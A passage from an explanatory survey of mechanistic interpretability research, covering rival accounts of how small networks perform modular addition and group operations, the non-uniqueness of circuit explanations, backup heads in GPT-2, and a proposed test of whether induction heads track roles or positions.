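| 5 + 9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 4 and 10 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock and contains no information about the answer. The numbers 1 and 7 have the same midpoint but a different sum, 8. A pizza network avoids this problem by using several frequencies, each with its own circle, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

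The two algorithms therefore differ in how the right answer's logit depends on *a* − *b*. Zhong and colleagues measured this with distance irrelevance, the average spread of the correct logits among pairs with the same difference, divided by their spread among all pairs. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. They also compared how sensitive the logits are to each of the two embeddings. Because averaging treats both inputs alike, the two sensitivities should be similar in the pizza network. Their cosine similarity was 0.99 there and 0.33 in the clock network.

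The two networks differed most clearly when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings. The pizza network's accuracy then fell to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*, as the formula predicts, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on *a* − *b*.

A researcher who tested only the clock formula could easily have missed the pizza algorithm. If a network followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula would still explain about 80% of the variation in its logits. In the real pizza network, with one circle kept, the clock formula explained 75% and the pizza formula 99%. Nanda and colleagues reported 95% for the clock formula in their network, which is too high for a pure pizza algorithm and so favours the clock. Circles in the embeddings don't distinguish the two algorithms, because both use them. Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary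 Transformers*, found similar periodic patterns in networks whose weights were mostly restricted to two or three values, but couldn't say which algorithm they had learned.

Most of the networks did not closely match either algorithm. Among the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, only 34% had clearly circular embeddings. In some of the others, the number embeddings lay along lines or more complicated curves.

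### Are the clock and the pizza one algorithm?

Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the two algorithms are really the same. They describe both kinds of network as using a rough version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. In the pizza network, for example, units with frequency 15 respond to numbers about four apart, because 59/15 is 3.93. This narrows down the answer much as knowing its remainder after division by 4 would. Units with other frequencies rule out other numbers until one answer is left. The clock network showed the same pattern.

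Several of these researchers then looked more closely at the first layer of MLP units. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, approximate the input to each unit by

cos(*wa* + *φ*) + cos(*wb* + *ψ*)

where *φ* and *ψ* are constants that differ from unit to unit. If *φ* equals *ψ* in every unit, the units receive only the midpoint of the two numbers, as in the pizza. In the pizza and clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation in these inputs, and in both cases the points formed the disc that midpoints would form. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results with either kind of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

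That conclusion goes too far. They themselves measured a large difference between the two kinds of network in how symmetrically the outputs respond to the two inputs. The clock network's success with a single circle is also hard to explain if the network has only the midpoint, because the midpoint gives almost no information about numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that, in networks with ordinary attention, some units also contain a term that depends directly on the sum. Even if such a term accounted for little of the variation, it could determine the output in the hardest cases.

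The two kinds of network therefore share much of their first layer but differ in how their outputs depend on *a* − *b*. Both combine several partial clues about the sum, so they run the same algorithm at that level of description but different ones at the level of individual operations.

A more detailed account can also fill in a step that a broader one leaves out. Nanda and colleagues had not explained how the MLP does its part of the computation. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Chun Hei Yip and colleagues treat the MLP units as terms in a numerical integral. Each unit adds the two cosines with its own constant *φ* = *ψ* and sets negative results to zero. A suitably weighted sum over many units is proportional to the pizza score, including the factor that depends on *a* − *b*.

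### The dispute over group operations

Modular addition is a group, a set of items with a rule for combining any two of them, such that every combination can be undone. Another group is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five cards, combined by doing one rearrangement after the other. Researchers trained small networks to combine rearrangements and disagreed about how the networks do it.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single algorithm for all groups. The network represents each item *a* by a matrix ρ(*a*), chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combination: ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). It then scores each possible answer *c* by

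tr ρ(*abc*⁻¹)

Here *c*⁻¹ is the item that undoes *c*, and the trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If *c* is the correct answer, *c*⁻¹ undoes *ab*, so the matrix is the identity, which has the largest trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), so the clock algorithm is a special case. In a network trained on the five-card task, the traces of two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits.

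Dashiell Stander and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) but concluded that the network never multiplies matrices. In their account, each MLP unit detects something like whether the combined rearrangement moves card 2 to place 4. The set of all rearrangements that do this is called a coset. If the combined rearrangement is in the coset, the unit's two inputs cancel and the unit stays inactive. If it isn't, the unit becomes active and raises the scores of all the rearrangements outside the coset. Enough of these units together rule out every wrong answer.

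Stander and colleagues supported their account with interventions on the trained network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these on networks trained to add with 53 as the divisor. Since 53 is prime, that group has no useful cosets, so the networks can't be running the coset algorithm. The accuracies were nevertheless very similar:

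| Intervention | Five cards | Addition with divisor 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's embeddings | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Make negative unit inputs positive instead of zero | 100% | 99.88% |

Passing these tests is hardly evidence for the coset account, although failing them would count against it. The comparison also shows how researchers can check any set of interventions, by repeating them on a network that can't be running the proposed algorithm.

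Wu and colleagues found that both earlier groups had described the individual units correctly. Chughtai and colleagues had reported that each unit's weights come from one family of matrices, and Stander and colleagues had reported that the weights are constant on cosets. Neither group explained how the units combine to give the answer. Wu and colleagues propose that the matrices in each family permute a small set of vectors, and that the network needs a unit for every ordered pair of those vectors.

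This explains why networks learn one family of 4-by-4 matrices much more often than another of the same size, a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest set of vectors that the first family shuffles has five members, so the network needs 5² = 25 units. The second family's smallest set has ten members, so the network needs 10² = 100 units.

Wu and colleagues also used both the coset account and their own to prove a minimum accuracy for each of 100 networks trained on the five-card task. The proofs based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. Those based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks and took about a third as long to check as running every input. They found specific ways in which many of the other networks didn't fit their account, and they claim to understand only about half of the networks. The 0% guarantee shows how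 much the coset account leaves unspecified, but doesn't refute it.

*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts, though Wu and colleagues claim only a step in that direction. Recent theoretical work now studies why training finds these families of matrices. One example is *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), which covers any finite group.

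### Many explanations for one network

More detailed measurements usually helped to separate the rival accounts in these disputes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria for a good explanation guarantee that only one explanation will meet them. They trained networks on Boolean functions, which take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and test every candidate explanation.

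More than one explanation met the criteria at every stage. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

It's not clear how far this result extends to larger models. A function of three yes-or-no inputs has only eight cases, so there are few on which rival explanations could predict different outputs. Researchers can test a language model on far more prompts, but it also has far more possible circuits, too many to list. They usually report the first circuit that passes their tests, without knowing how many others would pass.

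Causal abstraction relies on a map from a network's activity to an algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex.

Two different algorithms could pass the same tests if the map between the network's hidden vectors and each algorithm's variables is complicated enough. Suppose that every input produces a different hidden vector and that the network can produce every possible answer. Such a map can identify the input from its vector and calculate the value of each variable in the algorithm. When the researcher changes one of these values, the map can calculate the algorithm's new answer and select a hidden vector that makes the network give it. The network then passes every test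 even if only the map carries out the algorithm.

In the pizza algorithm, for example, a linear map can't get cos *w*(*a* + *b*) from the midpoint of two numbers, so a researcher who used only linear maps would correctly conclude that the network hadn't computed it yet. A nonlinear map could double the angle itself, and the researcher might credit the network with a step that it takes only later.

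Most studies use linear maps, so the theorem doesn't directly undermine their results. But researchers who use only linear maps are assuming that networks store information linearly, and a linear map may miss a variable stored in a curved arrangement. Sutter and colleagues argue that once nonlinear maps are allowed, there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match.

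Another response is to prefer explanations that predict results that weren't used to construct them. The pizza formula predicted which sums a network would get wrong when limited to one circle. The account by Wu and colleagues explained which matrices networks learn most often. A map flexible enough to fit any algorithm makes no such predictions, because it would fit the opposite result just as well.

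Some of the rival explanations may also be compatible. The Chinese remainder theorem, the pizza formula and the numerical integral can all be true of the same network because they describe it at different levels of detail. But a difference in detail can't reconcile two accounts that predict different behavior from the network, as the clock and the pizza do for sums such as 4 + 10.

### Comparing two models without naming their algorithm

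Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two models run the same algorithm without first specifying that algorithm. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The result depends on the level of detail and on which maps are allowed. Allowing more maps makes more networks count as implementations. If every map is allowed, differences between algorithms can disappear, as in the theorem by Sutter and colleagues.

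The method makes variants of each model by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then uses linear maps to check whether a model's internal vectors are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. The score, called congruity, is 0 if a model always resembles its own variant more, and 1 if its own variant and the other model are equally likely to be the closer match.

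To test this, Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and two count the numbers. They compiled the programs into transformers and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Variants of the same program had high congruity. The average congruity between different sorting programs was 0.43, but between sorting and counting programs it was only 0.01. Congruity can therefore detect partial similarity, which accuracy couldn't show here.

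They also tried the method on language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for this task. The average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. However, two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

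The method still requires a good deal of interpretation, because researchers must know which components they can change without affecting the algorithm. For the language models, Sun and Toneva identified these components from published circuits. If a published circuit leaves out a component that matters, the variants they treated as equivalent may not be.

### When backup heads hide the main ones

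Backup heads are one reason a circuit can leave out important components. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) show in *Slaying the Hydra* that backup heads can even make the less important of two groups of heads look like the more important one.

GPT-2 completes the sentence about John and Mary with a group of heads that copy the right name, and it has backups that become active when those heads fail. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each group with values from a different prompt and measured how far the preference for the right name fell. They then repeated this while holding components further along at their normal values, so that no backup could respond to the patch:

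| Heads patched | Backups free to respond | Averaged over sets of components held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Main heads | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup heads | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The usual test makes the backup heads seem about five times as important as the main heads. Holding other components fixed gives the ranking we would expect from the heads' behavior in the unpatched model.

Researchers don't usually know in advance which heads are backups, and testing every combination would take far too long. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore train a program to search for sets of heads with large joint effects. In tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, compared with the sets that faster approximate methods found, the program's sets were generally more necessary for the task and did less damage to other tasks when removed. The program did at least as well as exact patching of one head at a time.

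The circuit that Yang and colleagues found for identity rules may be incomplete. They chose heads by patching them one at a time, so a head with a good backup could have scored too low to be counted. Ablating the heads they found shows that the model needs those heads, but not that the list is complete. If any missing heads handle information about roles differently, the procedure inferred from the circuit could also be wrong.

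### Roles or positions? A worked comparison

In the identity-rule experiments, only the order of the words defined their roles, so the results left open whether the three-stage circuit carries a role, such as "the A word", or only a position, such as "the first word".

One solution is to give the roles their own marks. In these examples, x marks the A word and y marks the B word:

```
x cup y tree = cup
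x blue y nine = blue
x fork y moon =
```

The two procedures can then be written as RASP programs. Leave out the marks and equals signs as separate tokens. Let `mark` be 0 for a word marked x, 1 for a word marked y and 2 for the word after an equals sign. Let `place` be the word's place in its example, counting from 0, and let `final` be 1 for the word after an equals sign and 0 for the rest. As before, `same` finds the earlier copy of a word in the same example. The role-based program is

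```
found  = aggregate(same, mark)
next   = aggregate(select(final, 1, ==), found)
answer = aggregate(select(example, example, ==) and select(mark, next, ==), tokens)
```

and the position-based program is

```
found  = aggregate(same, place)
next   = aggregate(select(final, 1, ==), found)
answer = aggregate(select(example, example, ==) and select(place, next, ==), tokens)
```

In the prompt above, `mark` and `place` are equal for every word, so all the variables in the two programs have the same values, and both programs output "fork". If every prompt has this order, we can't distinguish the programs using probes and patches.

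Now swap the two marked words in the last line, so that it reads `y moon x fork =`. Both programs still find 0 in the solved examples. The role-based program returns the word marked x, which is "fork", and the position-based program returns the first word, "moon". Adding an unmarked word, "lamp", also makes it possible to test for a model that simply copies the word three tokens before the equals sign:

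| Last line of the prompt | By role | By place | By distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x fork y moon = | fork | fork | fork |
| y moon x fork = | fork | moon | moon |
| x fork lamp y moon = | fork | fork | lamp |
| lamp x fork y moon = | fork | lamp | fork |

The role-based answer to the second line is also its last word, which some models tend to repeat whatever the rule. The test therefore also needs ABB examples, such as `x cup y tree = tree`. After these, the role-based answer to `y moon x fork =` is "moon", and the position-based answer is "fork". A model that answers "fork" after ABA examples and "moon" after ABB examples is using the marks. One that gives the opposite answers is using positions or distances, and one that answers "fork" both times may just be repeating the last word.

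Following places wouldn't be a mistake here, because x comes first in every solved example, so both rules fit. Varying the order in the examples would test whether a model can use roles when it has to. For instance, the second example could be `y nine x blue = blue`. The repeated word would then come first in one example and second in the other, but it would have the mark x in both. A model might follow places when both rules fit and switch to marks when only the marks rule fits.

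A researcher could use the same prompts to test the heads directly. Adapting Wessel's method, they could copy the outputs of only the symbolic induction heads from an ABA prompt with the marks in the usual order into the prompt `y moon x fork =`. The patch should make "fork" more likely if those heads encode a role, and "moon" more likely if they encode a position or a distance.
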